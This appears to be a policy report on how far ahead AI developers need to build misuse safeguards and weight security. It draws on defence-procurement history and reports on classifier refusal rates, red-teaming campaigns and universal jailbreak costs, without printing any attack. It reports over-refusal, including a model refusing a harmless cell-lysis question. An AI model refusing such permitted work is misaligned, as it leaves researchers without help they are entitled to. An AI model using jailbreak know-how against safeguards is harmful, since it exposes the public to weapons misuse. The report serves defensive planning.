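Waiting also doesn't produce every kind of information. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing, which means expanding a technology and observing the results. Waiting delays the benefits, while doing risks an irreversible expansion. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much a company may expand the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways a company might privately learn about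 the danger. A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows usually does so because it expects to learn something, and in their model the public also benefits from that caution.

The proof requires a regulator who can work out the best path from public information and then measure and enforce the cap, which would be hard for regulators who have trouble measuring capability at all. But the general idea of moving in steps has wider support, since Acemoglu and Lensman also find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks as it goes.

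### What early safeguards have cost

There are some measurements of *a*. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers using written lists of permitted and forbidden topics. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a prototype built mainly to resist attack refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which was too much for a public product. An improved version covering the same chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects refused about 1.74%.

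A third version covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of a set of automated attempts to get round the model's safety training, compared with 14% without classifiers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which is about 19 more refusals. Running the model took 23.7% more computing.

A year later these burdens were much smaller. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a new system alongside real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of the traffic. A first check that takes little computing screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second check that takes more. The paper's 40-fold reduction in computing is relative to an intermediate design that needed about 50% more than the older system. The new system needs a little under 4% of the older system's computing,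 which would bring the 23.7% overhead down to about 1%.

Refusals therefore fell nearly eightfold between the two systems. If refusals were the only harm from acting early, a planner who had once considered a month early and a month late equally bad would now accept only a 12% chance of being late, and would aim to be ready in about eight and a half months instead of 18. Anthropic made its safeguards less burdensome partly by building the more burdensome ones and paying people to attack them, so a company that had simply waited for less burdensome safeguards would have learned less.

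Averages across all traffic also obscure which users are most affected by wrongful refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that these refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher's complaint, gives an example from biology. The researcher's colleague asked several models to explain a method of selectively breaking open cells in patient samples, which laboratories use when looking for microbes by their DNA. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, as did all four open-weight models, one of them for five cents. The colleague, an expert in the technique, scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and the Opus 5 answer at 75%.

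This was one prompt from one pair of researchers, so it can't tell us how often such refusals happen. But it illustrates how a small average burden can hide a large one for a biologist who works on such questions all day. It is also relevant to b, because a refusal prevents less harm than the developer supposes if an open-weight model can supply the same *dangerous* help. The example doesn't establish that an open-weight model can do so, since the question was harmless.

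### GPT-2 as a disputed false alarm

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and withheld the largest version because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. It released progressively larger versions over the next nine months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built and published a copy of similar size. GPT-2 was weak compared with the models of 2026, and many people now remember the episode as a false alarm.

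Critics complained at the time that OpenAI was seeking publicity and keeping outside researchers from studying the model. Defenders replied that the delay did little harm and gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text. The lack of misuse doesn't settle the dispute, because it would be equally likely if the model had never been dangerous or if the delay had worked. The students' copy is some evidence that the model was never dangerous, but it isn't proof.

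People who remember an episode like this as a false alarm may ignore a real warning later. Nobody has a good estimate of how large this effect is for AI, but a planner who aims for the 10th percentile should expect to cause false alarms often. Stating the probability openly may reduce the effect. OpenAI called its 2019 decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right, but headlines still described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release.

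## How defence planners match threat forecasts to long procurement times

Defence ministries have ordered equipment based on forecasts of when threats will arrive for about a century. They have sometimes started too late, and sometimes responded to false alarms that were far more expensive than the one over GPT-2. A warship or an interceptor missile takes years to design and build, so a ministry has to choose one before it knows what the enemy will have when it is ready. These lead times are much longer than those in AI. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), major US weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and GAO expects that figure to rise.

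### How the Pentagon ties a weapon to a forecast

The process begins with a Validated On-line Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report on the threats to a particular weapon. According to the Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021), a steering group from the programme office, the intelligence agencies and the testers agrees which parts of the weapon matter most and which threats are relevant to them. An intelligence centre then writes the report, and for some of the most important programmes the Defense Intelligence Agency has to validate it. The people buying the weapon therefore help to decide what the report covers, but they don't write it.

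The programme office, with help from intelligence analysts, also names the enemy capabilities that would defeat the weapon, which the Pentagon calls critical intelligence parameters. The real ones are mostly secret, but suppose that an aircraft's mission depends on getting within 50 kilometres of a radar undetected. An enemy radar that could detect it at 80 kilometres would breach the parameter. Such a parameter is similar to a capability threshold, except that it describes the ability to beat one particular piece of equipment. An AI developer could also write such parameters, for instance by naming in advance the attack technique that would make its classifier useless.

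Analysts then watch for the enemy capability while engineers build the weapon. The Department of Defense's standing instruction *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) requires the armed services to compare the threat's timetable with the programme's, and to plan and fund upgrades before a breach can occur. If one occurs anyway, the programme manager must convene a Configuration Steering Board, a panel of senior officials that considers changes to the design. The result may be a revised requirement, an upgrade or a new programme. This review is a fallback, and if the forecasting has gone well, the money for the fix is already set aside.

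The instruction also requires designers to plan for the threat they expect at least ten years after the weapon first becomes operational. A programme that takes the average 12 years therefore needs a forecast of enemy weapons at least 22 years ahead when work begins. Nobody can forecast weapons that far ahead with any precision, which is presumably why the department also asks for continuous monitoring.

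The Department of the Air Force's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2025) requires intelligence centres to monitor the parameters continuously if resources allow, and asks for warnings ahead of a breach only "as able". The Pentagon began winding down its old process for approving requirements in August 2025, but the Space Force (2026) still requires approved parameters under the replacement. It also wants the sponsors of a new requirement to list emerging technologies that would badly weaken it if an enemy fielded them. Making such a list takes little effort, and AI planners could do the same.

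### When the forecasters fall behind

A procedure like this needs enough analysts to produce threat assessments on time. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019) found that the Missile Defense Agency, which builds US defences against ballistic missiles, was getting its assessments late. Intelligence officials blamed a surge in missile activity abroad, which had increased demand for assessments, and a change in their own procedures. The Missile Defense Agency made the delays worse by not ranking its requests by importance. Because of the delays, it had sometimes relied on outdated information.

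The agency also built its own models of enemy missiles and tested its weapons against them, but the intelligence agencies had not validated those models. GAO warned that errors or bias in them could go unnoticed. The two sides later set up quarterly meetings and a joint modelling programme to share the forecasting. They formalised the arrangement in May 2022, nearly two and a half years after the public report.

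AI testers could easily run into the first of these problems. When progress is fast, more models need testing and a late assessment does the most harm. A plan that depends on prompt assessments should include the testers' backlog in the lead time.

### Schedules that slip without moving the end date

GAO reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes in 2026. Some had postponed important intermediate steps without changing their delivery dates, and others had not yet set new dates. GAO doubts that the unchanged dates are realistic. If a test slips by six months and the delivery date doesn't change, the programme has either found a way to work faster or used up six months of buffer without telling anyone, and an outsider who sees only the delivery date can't tell which.

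The Pentagon has a faster route for prototypes and early production, which programmes are supposed to complete in five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technologies. Nine programmes that started with several such technologies made limited progress in developing them. GAO wants the department to develop immature technologies separately and admit a programme only when its technologies are ready, and the department agreed. The equivalent for AI safeguards would be to do the uncertain research long before any threshold is near, so that only predictable engineering remains when the forecast date moves earlier.

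### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British government told the armed forces to budget on the assumption that the Empire would not fight a great war for ten years. Winston Churchill, then the minister for war and air, had suggested the assumption. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that nobody could rule out war for so long, and that the country might be left nine and a half years from being prepared.

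The 1919 assumption proved correct as a forecast, with ten years to spare, but renewing it caused trouble. In 1928 Churchill, by then in charge of the Treasury, persuaded his colleagues to make the rule perpetual. A Cabinet minute from that year, *The Basis of Service Estimates*, includes the recommended wording, "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". The recommendations also called for reviews of the assumption, but it would stand until someone successfully argued for dropping it.

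Under the start-date formula, a forecast that always puts war ten years away never requires rearmament to begin. If rearmament takes five years, the latest start date is always five years away. A planner who had kept to the original date of 1929 would have had to start by 1924 or explain why the forecast had changed.

Britain went to war in September 1939, so the assumption that it would not fight a major war for ten years became false in September 1929. Nobody could have known that then, but by 1931 some in the government had doubts. The prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, wanted to abolish the rule, but his foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, blocked him. In April of that year the head of the navy, Sir Frederick Field, reported that the fleet could not protect British trade in a war. The Cabinet abandoned the rule on 23 March 1932, after Japan had attacked Manchuria and Shanghai. Because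 of the Depression, it warned the services not to treat the decision as permission to spend.

Abandoning the bad forecast did not start any work. The Cabinet took another two and a half years to decide, in the autumn of 1934, to make good the accumulated deficiencies over the next five years. That programme would end in the autumn of 1939, when war began, so it had no buffer.

How much damage the rule itself did is disputed. Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, concludes that its effect was minimal. The spending figures partly support this view. Defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £102 million in 1932, but nearly nine-tenths of the fall came in the first two years, when Britain was sending its wartime forces home. Money also stayed short after the rule ended. But the service chiefs complained that the rule had left them with serious deficiencies, and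 the Treasury could cite it to refuse their requests for more money. Both accounts may be partly right, since a government that has already decided not to spend can use a ten-year assumption to justify that decision.

An AI developer could repeat the mistake over much shorter timescales. If its safety team reports every quarter that a threshold is "at least a year away", and the protection takes nine months to put in place, the start date always stays three months in the future. Giving the forecast as a calendar date makes the repeated delay easier to notice.

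### The missile gap

American planners in the late 1950s made the opposite error. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In August 1958, the US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Politicians and journalists began to talk about a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

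The missile gap in fact favoured the United States. In September 1961, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, after the first successful spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union. Historians usually put the number in service at about four. Soviet leaders had found their first intercontinental missile clumsy and chosen to wait for a better one.

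Part of the error arose because many people took the 1958 estimate of what Soviet industry *could* build as a prediction of what it *would* build. AI forecasts are easy to misread in the same way. A trend in computing power indicates what a company could train by a certain date, but the company may decide to use its computing power for something else.

Military interests and secrecy also shaped the dispute. The Air Force would operate most of the new weapons, and its intelligence staff repeatedly gave higher figures than Army and Navy intelligence did. President Eisenhower doubted the gap because of photographs from secret U-2 flights, though the flights had covered only part of the Soviet Union. He would not publish the photographs, which were the best evidence available, so he couldn't use them to persuade the people arguing in public, most of whom had not seen them.

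US missile spending continued after the forecast of a missile gap proved false. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. Less than two months later Kennedy asked Congress for money to speed up missile programmes, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. The administration had other reasons for wanting them, including the need for missiles that could survive a first strike, so the false estimate doesn't explain the whole build-up. But a large programme acquires factories and supporters that remain after the original reason for it has gone.

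One could reasonably defend the early spending under the cost rule as insurance against an unlikely case, because being 500 missiles behind would have been much worse than building too many. But that argument doesn't justify treating the unlikely case as the expected one, and a planner who does that can no longer recognise good news.

### Ready to deploy within three years

In the 1990s the United States tried a compromise between building and waiting. In November 1995 US intelligence agencies estimated that no country besides the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states within 15 years. Early in 1996 the Clinton administration adopted a national missile defence plan known as "3+3". The Pentagon would spend three years developing a system. If the threat then justified deployment, the system would be in place three years later, in 2003 at the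 earliest. If not, engineers would go on improving the system while keeping it within three years of deployment.

This was meant to shorten the lead time without buying the whole defence, much as a company might finish a classifier and leave it switched off. It avoided committing the country to technology that would soon be out of date, but it would work only if the government got at least three years' warning and three years was really enough to complete the defence.

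Many Republicans in Congress favoured missile defence and distrusted the 1995 estimate, which also left out Alaska and Hawaii. Congress set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. Its nine members included the physicist Richard Garwin, a prominent critic of missile defence, but their July 1998 report was unanimous. They found that North Korea or Iran could have a missile able to strike the United States within about five years of deciding to build one, and that the US government might not know about the decision for several of those years.

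If the five-year figure was right, deployment would take three of those years, leaving the United States two years to notice a foreign decision and make its own. If noticing and deciding took three years, the defence would be a year late. The commission had thus undermined the plan's main assumption, though it said nothing about whether the interceptors worked.

On 31 August 1998, less than seven weeks after the report, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. The third stage, which surprised American analysts, failed to put a satellite into orbit. The rocket was not a weapon that could reach the contiguous states, but the launch made the commission look prescient. In January 1999 the Pentagon increased planned funding but moved its target for deployment from 2003 to 2005 because the engineering needed more time. In September 2000, after two of the first three interception tests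 had failed, Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

George W. Bush ordered deployment in December 2002, and the first interceptor went into its silo in Alaska 19 months later, in July 2004. That was less than three years, so the years of development had shortened the last step. However, the Pentagon installed the interceptors before it had tested them thoroughly, and later tests had a mixed record. A protection described as "ready to deploy" may therefore not yet have been shown to work reliably.

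North Korea first tested a missile of intercontinental range in July 2017, almost 22 years after the 1995 estimate. The estimate was therefore right about the date, though it is remembered as complacent. The commission was not necessarily wrong either, because the intelligence agencies counted from 1995, while the commission counted from whenever a foreign government decided to build a missile. A country that decided in 2005 and took five years would have had its missile in 2010, which is consistent with both forecasts.

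Someone planning AI safeguards needs to estimate both when a capability is likely to appear and how quickly a developer could produce it after deciding to. A forecast that no open-weight model will have a given ability for two years may be sound even if a determined company could produce one within six months of deciding to. The two-year forecast helps to set the budget. The six-month estimate determines how close to completion a protection has to be kept, and it matters most when outsiders would not see the decision being made.

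Who controlled the forecast mattered here too, but the commission handled this better than the participants in the missile-gap debate had. Its members disagreed about missile defence but agreed about the threat, which made their finding harder to dismiss as advocacy. They also made no recommendation on whether to deploy missile defences.

### Where AI differs

The most obvious difference from defence is that AI planners may get only months of warning. But a planner's difficulty depends on the ratio of lead time to warning, so a nine-month safeguard with six months of warning is late for the same reason as a nine-year ship with six years of warning. Defence review procedures don't transfer, though, because a board that meets every quarter could use up half of a six-month warning before its first discussion. AI planners would therefore have to agree beforehand what a breach will trigger.

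In the Pentagon's system, a foreign government builds the threat, an intelligence agency forecasts it and a programme office buys the defence. An AI developer builds its own models, forecasts the threat from them and provides much of the defence. It can therefore delay the threat, which a missile defence planner cannot do. But it also has a stake in the forecast's result, and letting it write, run and grade its own tests resembles the Missile Defense Agency's use of unvalidated threat models.

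Analysts also can't count dangerous models the way they counted missile launchers in satellite photographs. One copy of a model's weights can become thousands in a day, so the number of copies means little. The threat depends on what a model can do, which only tests reveal, and a better tester may find an ability that earlier ones missed. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the models inside can do. A mistaken belief in an AI "gap" could therefore last longer than belief in the missile gap did. Open-weight models are easier to assess, because anyone with enough computing power can test them and settle at least some of the argument.

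In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl (2022) compare talk of an AI race with the missile gap and warn that the United States has raced before against rivals whose strength was exaggerated. They are mainly concerned about racing to build AI, where a false alarm can provoke the other side. Safeguards carry less of that risk, because a rival has little reason to feel threatened by a classifier that blocks questions about weapons.

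Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, rejects the comparison with weapons. He argues that AI is an enabling technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile, with many uses and mostly private development. This is a strong objection to borrowing the Pentagon's idea of an enemy or treating every advance as part of a threat. It is a weaker objection to the scheduling argument, which assumes only that a harmful capability may arrive before a slow defence is ready, as a flood may arrive before a town has finished its flood wall.

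## How long misuse safeguards take to build

Safeguards against weapons misuse take longer to build than the advance warning developers have publicly given of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic worked on its ASL-3 safeguards for at least seven months before activating them in May 2025. OpenAI released its first model with comparable safeguards two months later, after what it described as more than a year of work on biological and chemical risks. Most of the time seems to go into deciding what to block and testing whether people can get around it, since training the software is quick.

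### Deciding what to block

The work begins with threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse a model and which parts of their plan it would help with. Anthropic consulted Deloitte, a professional services firm, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and drew on an expert workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum. It concluded that a novice trying to make such a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

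Anthropic concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks because it had concluded that a novice gains little from extracting one forbidden fact. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its protections, and a universal one works on most questions in a subject. Anthropic admits that its safeguards offer less protection if a small amount of help is enough to cause harm.

OpenAI mapped the stages by which someone might turn a known respiratory virus into a weapon, then picked out the steps that an attacker could not skip and where AI would help most. Its threshold for High capability in biology concerns help for novices, but the outside experts also worried about help for people who were already skilled. OpenAI added safeguards against that kind of help before launching ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user, according to the product's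 system card (a safety document that accompanies a release). Neither company's account includes how long the threat modelling took.

Next, companies must write rules that a classifier can apply. Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited uses, uses that could be permissible but are relevant to the threat, and clearly permissible uses. OpenAI's categories for biology are similar: help with weapons, high-risk work that could also serve vaccine research, and general explanations. The middle category needs the most judgment, because the same laboratory method can serve a vaccine developer or an attacker. Companies need biologists to make these judgments. OpenAI employed people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology to help create and check its test data, according to *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025).

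### Training and testing the classifiers

Anthropic used its written rules to generate artificial examples of questions and answers in each category, then trained language models on them to recognise the harmful ones. Anthropic can train a new version in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, though deploying it sometimes takes days. The first version took much longer because researchers had to develop the method.

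For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI built a two-step system like the one Anthropic later tested. The first step flags anything related to biology. In the second, a reasoning model classifies the flagged content and determines whether the user may see it. The system checks the agent's calls to outside tools as well as the user's messages and the final answer, so an agent needs more checking than a simple chatbot.

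Automated tests can then show whether a new version is better than the last. Anthropic tested its classifiers on attacks that had worked against an early version. The system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks blocked 93.1% of these test attacks, and the version prepared for release blocked 98.3%. Such tests are fast, but they contain only attacks that someone has already thought of.

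### Red-teaming

Developers therefore pay people to attack the safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. Red-teaming is the longest stage with published dates. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which the institute broke a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and the institute tried again. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched all of them before release, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*.

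OpenAI also ran three other testing campaigns that took more than 5,000 hours in total, which is more than 12 weeks of work for ten people working 40 hours a week. Hiring more testers is hard because few people know both how to break models and how to judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous. OpenAI recruited people with each skill and paired them for the most sophisticated attacks. One group of 16 researchers with relevant doctorates made 110 attempts, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*.

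Anthropic did much of its red-teaming before it had a product to protect. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early classifier, and none found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours. In a later public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four answered all eight. Those four took 50 hours on average, and none took less than about 33.

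These results came from research versions of the classifiers. The ones Anthropic deployed were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic warned that they might be easier to defeat. They also covered a different subject, biology.

Automated attacks can now do part of this work. According to Forkast, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one older Nvidia chip to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A thousand such chips would take about 29 days, and 2,000 would take about half that. Renting more chips to shorten the search is easier for a developer than hiring more virologists.

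### Reducing false alarms

A classifier that survives red-teaming may still refuse too many harmless questions. To correct this, developers need traffic from ordinary users, whose questions differ from those of red-teamers. OpenAI got that traffic by running early versions of its biological safeguards on o3 and other models that it still rated below High. OpenAI says this trial greatly improved technical performance and exposed problems in how its human reviewers handled cases. A developer that doesn't deploy a safeguard until a model has the dangerous ability has to make these corrections when the safeguard is already needed.

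### Monitoring, vetted users and repairs

Some parts of a safeguard operate mainly after release. Offline monitoring uses slower, more powerful classifiers to check past conversations. This is too late to stop an answer, but it can find jailbreaks that the live system missed and count its false alarms.

Researchers with a legitimate need can ask for exemptions from some safeguards. Anthropic manually checks that an applicant's organisation is genuine, has basic security and has followed Anthropic's rules, then exempts it from particular classifiers and keeps monitoring its use. OpenAI was still building its equivalent programme when it released ChatGPT Agent. The delay inconvenienced legitimate researchers but was safe because it didn't help attackers.

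The people who repair safeguards have to be ready on release day because repairs can't wait. Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months. In one experiment, it divided about 16,000 attack prompts by date, used language models to write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on those variations. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. However, refusals on difficult but harmless biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, so a hurried repair can undo some of the work done to reduce false alarms.

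Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to get through, and predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If each repair took ten days, a new public jailbreak every 50 days would reach the looser limit of one day in five. If repairs took two days, it would take one every ten days to reach that limit. Faster repair can therefore make up for a weaker classifier, at least against jailbreaks that the company hears about. To hear about more of them, Anthropic pays outsiders up to $26,000 for a report and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets.

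### How Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards came together

Anthropic was already paying outsiders to look for jailbreaks in 2024, and by October it was building ASL-3 safeguards. Sharma and colleagues published the classifier research in January 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it judged that the model didn't need the ASL-3 safeguards because it was far enough below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the model had improved somewhat on tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic thought later models might soon approach or cross the threshold.

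After that release the company decided to put the new protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not established that the model needed them. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it wanted to be able to apply the protections before they were required and to start early on the refinements it expected them to need. It then opened a new bounty programme, with rewards of up to $25,000, to test the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). In May it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards on, though it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold.

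About three months passed between the February assessment and the May release. That period covers only the last part of the work, so it understates the lead time for a safeguard of this kind.

Anthropic's threshold covered four kinds of weapon, but the first classifiers it deployed covered only biological ones, and the company was still considering whether to add others. Starting with biological weapons was probably sensible, since Anthropic regarded these protections as a first version. But a planner who records only the date a safeguard went live would miss that it was incomplete.

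### OpenAI's advance notices

On 18 June 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected coming models to reach High capability in biology. It released ChatGPT Agent, the first model it treated as High, 29 days later, on 17 July. The company had no definite evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. But earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it thought that several small improvements could together bring a model to it.

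OpenAI gave less notice for cybersecurity. In the system card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, a coding model from November 2025, it predicted that models would cross the High threshold "in the near future". On 10 December, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. Scores on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% to 76% between its August and November models. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High on 5 February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

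| Public warning | First release treated as past the threshold, or possibly past it | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 3 months |
| OpenAI, High in biology, 18 June 2025 | ChatGPT Agent, 17 July 2025 | 29 days |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity, 10 December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 57 days |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity, 7 August 2026 | Astra, 3 September 2026 | 27 days |

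The Astra notice concerned a model that OpenAI had already tested, while the other three were predictions about future models. Even so, none of the four gave much more than three months' warning. If a company had started building biological safeguards on the day of OpenAI's June notice and needed a year, it would have finished 11 months after ChatGPT Agent came out. That may overstate the delay, because OpenAI's "more than a year" covers all its work on biological and chemical risk, not just building safeguards.

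OpenAI itself had more than 29 days' warning. It tests models for dangerous abilities while they are still in training, and UK AISI had started trying to break OpenAI's safeguards a month before the public notice. The notices are a better guide to how much warning outsiders get.

Planning as though each new model could reach High largely removes the need for a precise forecast. The safeguard has to be ready for the next release, whenever that is, and the company has to keep paying to maintain it after that. This is easier than planning around a forecast date. OpenAI hadn't finished all its preparations when it adopted the policy. In December it was still planning to introduce a trusted access programme for people who defend computer systems.

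### How hard the safeguards are to break

UK AISI has measured the improvement in safeguards by timing how long its own experts took to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. They tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The experts needed ten minutes and a publicly known method to jailbreak the earlier system, and more than seven hours and a new method to jailbreak the later one, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That is about 40 times as much effort, but the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

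How much safeguards have improved depends heavily on which system and subject attackers choose. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, gives jailbreaking times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off its external monitors.

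In a public attack competition, UK AISI found that models' general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack. The institute attributes the rest mostly to how much effort developers put into defences. If that is right, developers can't count on capability gains to replace that effort.

Newer measurements support the same conclusion but use different units. In 2026 UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. In July the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tested four leading models on chemical, biological and cyber attacks and estimated the cost of a reliable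 universal jailbreak. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. It did break the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models, which suggests the cheapest attack cost no more than about $140.

OpenAI's own tests, reported in September, show a further gain with Astra. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share it didn't refuse fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. These figures cover only the model's own refusals, and separate classifiers provide another layer of protection.

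These figures don't measure how much harm the safeguards prevent. Hours of expert effort are a poor guide to how long a novice would take, and UK AISI expects novices to take far longer. But an expert who finds a jailbreak can share it, and the next person may then need almost no effort to use it until the developer fixes the weakness.

A jailbroken model may give worse answers than a model without safeguards. In Anthropic's public challenge, graders gave the winning answers about 70% as many points for detail, on average, as answers from a model without safeguards. But the attackers moved on as soon as they reached a passing score, so they might have extracted more if they had continued. On one of the eight questions, their answers scored higher than those from the model without safeguards.

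### What a company can reuse

A company that has built one safeguard can reuse parts of it for the next, including the traffic-screening software, offline monitors, bounty programme and repair team. It can also reuse the general method of turning written rules into training examples, which Anthropic developed to guard against chemical weapons and then used for biological ones. By 2026 Anthropic was also running classifiers against dangerous cyber uses on Claude Fable 5, and had drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. A shared scale would help the repair team decide more quickly how urgently to act on a new report.

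For a new subject, the company still has to redo the threat model, the rules and the tests, and find experts. Davies's gap between five hours and ten minutes suggests that protecting one subject doesn't automatically protect others. UK AISI explains that developers often build extra monitors for only one kind of misuse, so help with other kinds is much easier to get.

Rules of this kind are also harder to apply to cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge and a classifier that blocks the topic would block the defenders too. OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rely on restricting knowledge or on vetting users alone. Vetting therefore matters more than it did in biology, and a company that finished its other biology safeguards before its vetting programme may need to build vetting first for cybersecurity.

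The invented nine-month project from earlier gives a rough idea of the saving. Suppose that reusing old software cuts the building stage from four months to two, so that the project takes seven months. Cutting building to nothing would save no more time, because writing the new tests also takes two months and the final testing can't begin without them. But if the company had already done the design and written the tests, the project would take five months. Design and test writing need experts more than computing power, and the company can do both before any model is close to the threshold.

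## Security upgrades that must begin years ahead

Security for model weights is usually the slowest of the protections that a developer builds itself. Engineers can retrain a classifier in an hour, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service also requires suitable buildings, chips, suppliers and staff. Weight security must also be ready first, so the start-date formula subtracts the longest lead time from the earliest ready date.

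### RAND's five security levels

Most plans for protecting model weights refer to a scale of security levels that RAND set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) after interviewing about 30 security and AI experts. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should usually stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
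|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations, which they can run over 100 times a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
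| SL5 | The most capable states on their few top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, highly trusted suppliers, eight layers |

The number of layers rises because intelligence agencies collect software flaws that nobody else knows about. An attacker with two such flaws may get through one layer and be caught at the next, while an attacker with 50 may get through several.

RAND thought developers could complete most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they prioritised them. These included cutting the number of people with access to the weights and moving all copies onto a few monitored systems. For defences against the most capable attackers, RAND suggested a period such as five years, and it considered SL5 impossible at the time. It did not estimate a lead time for each level, but the lead time for SL4 is presumably between one and five years, which is a wide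 range to plan with.

The experts also disagreed about what the top levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Much of the slow work is unnecessary if the first group is right, and starting it earlier won't help if the second group is.

Later estimates also put the finish date for SL5 around 2029, five years after RAND's report. Nevo, the report's lead author, proposed a US national effort lasting two to three years in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He wrote that if national security depended on such protection tomorrow, the country would still be years from having it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

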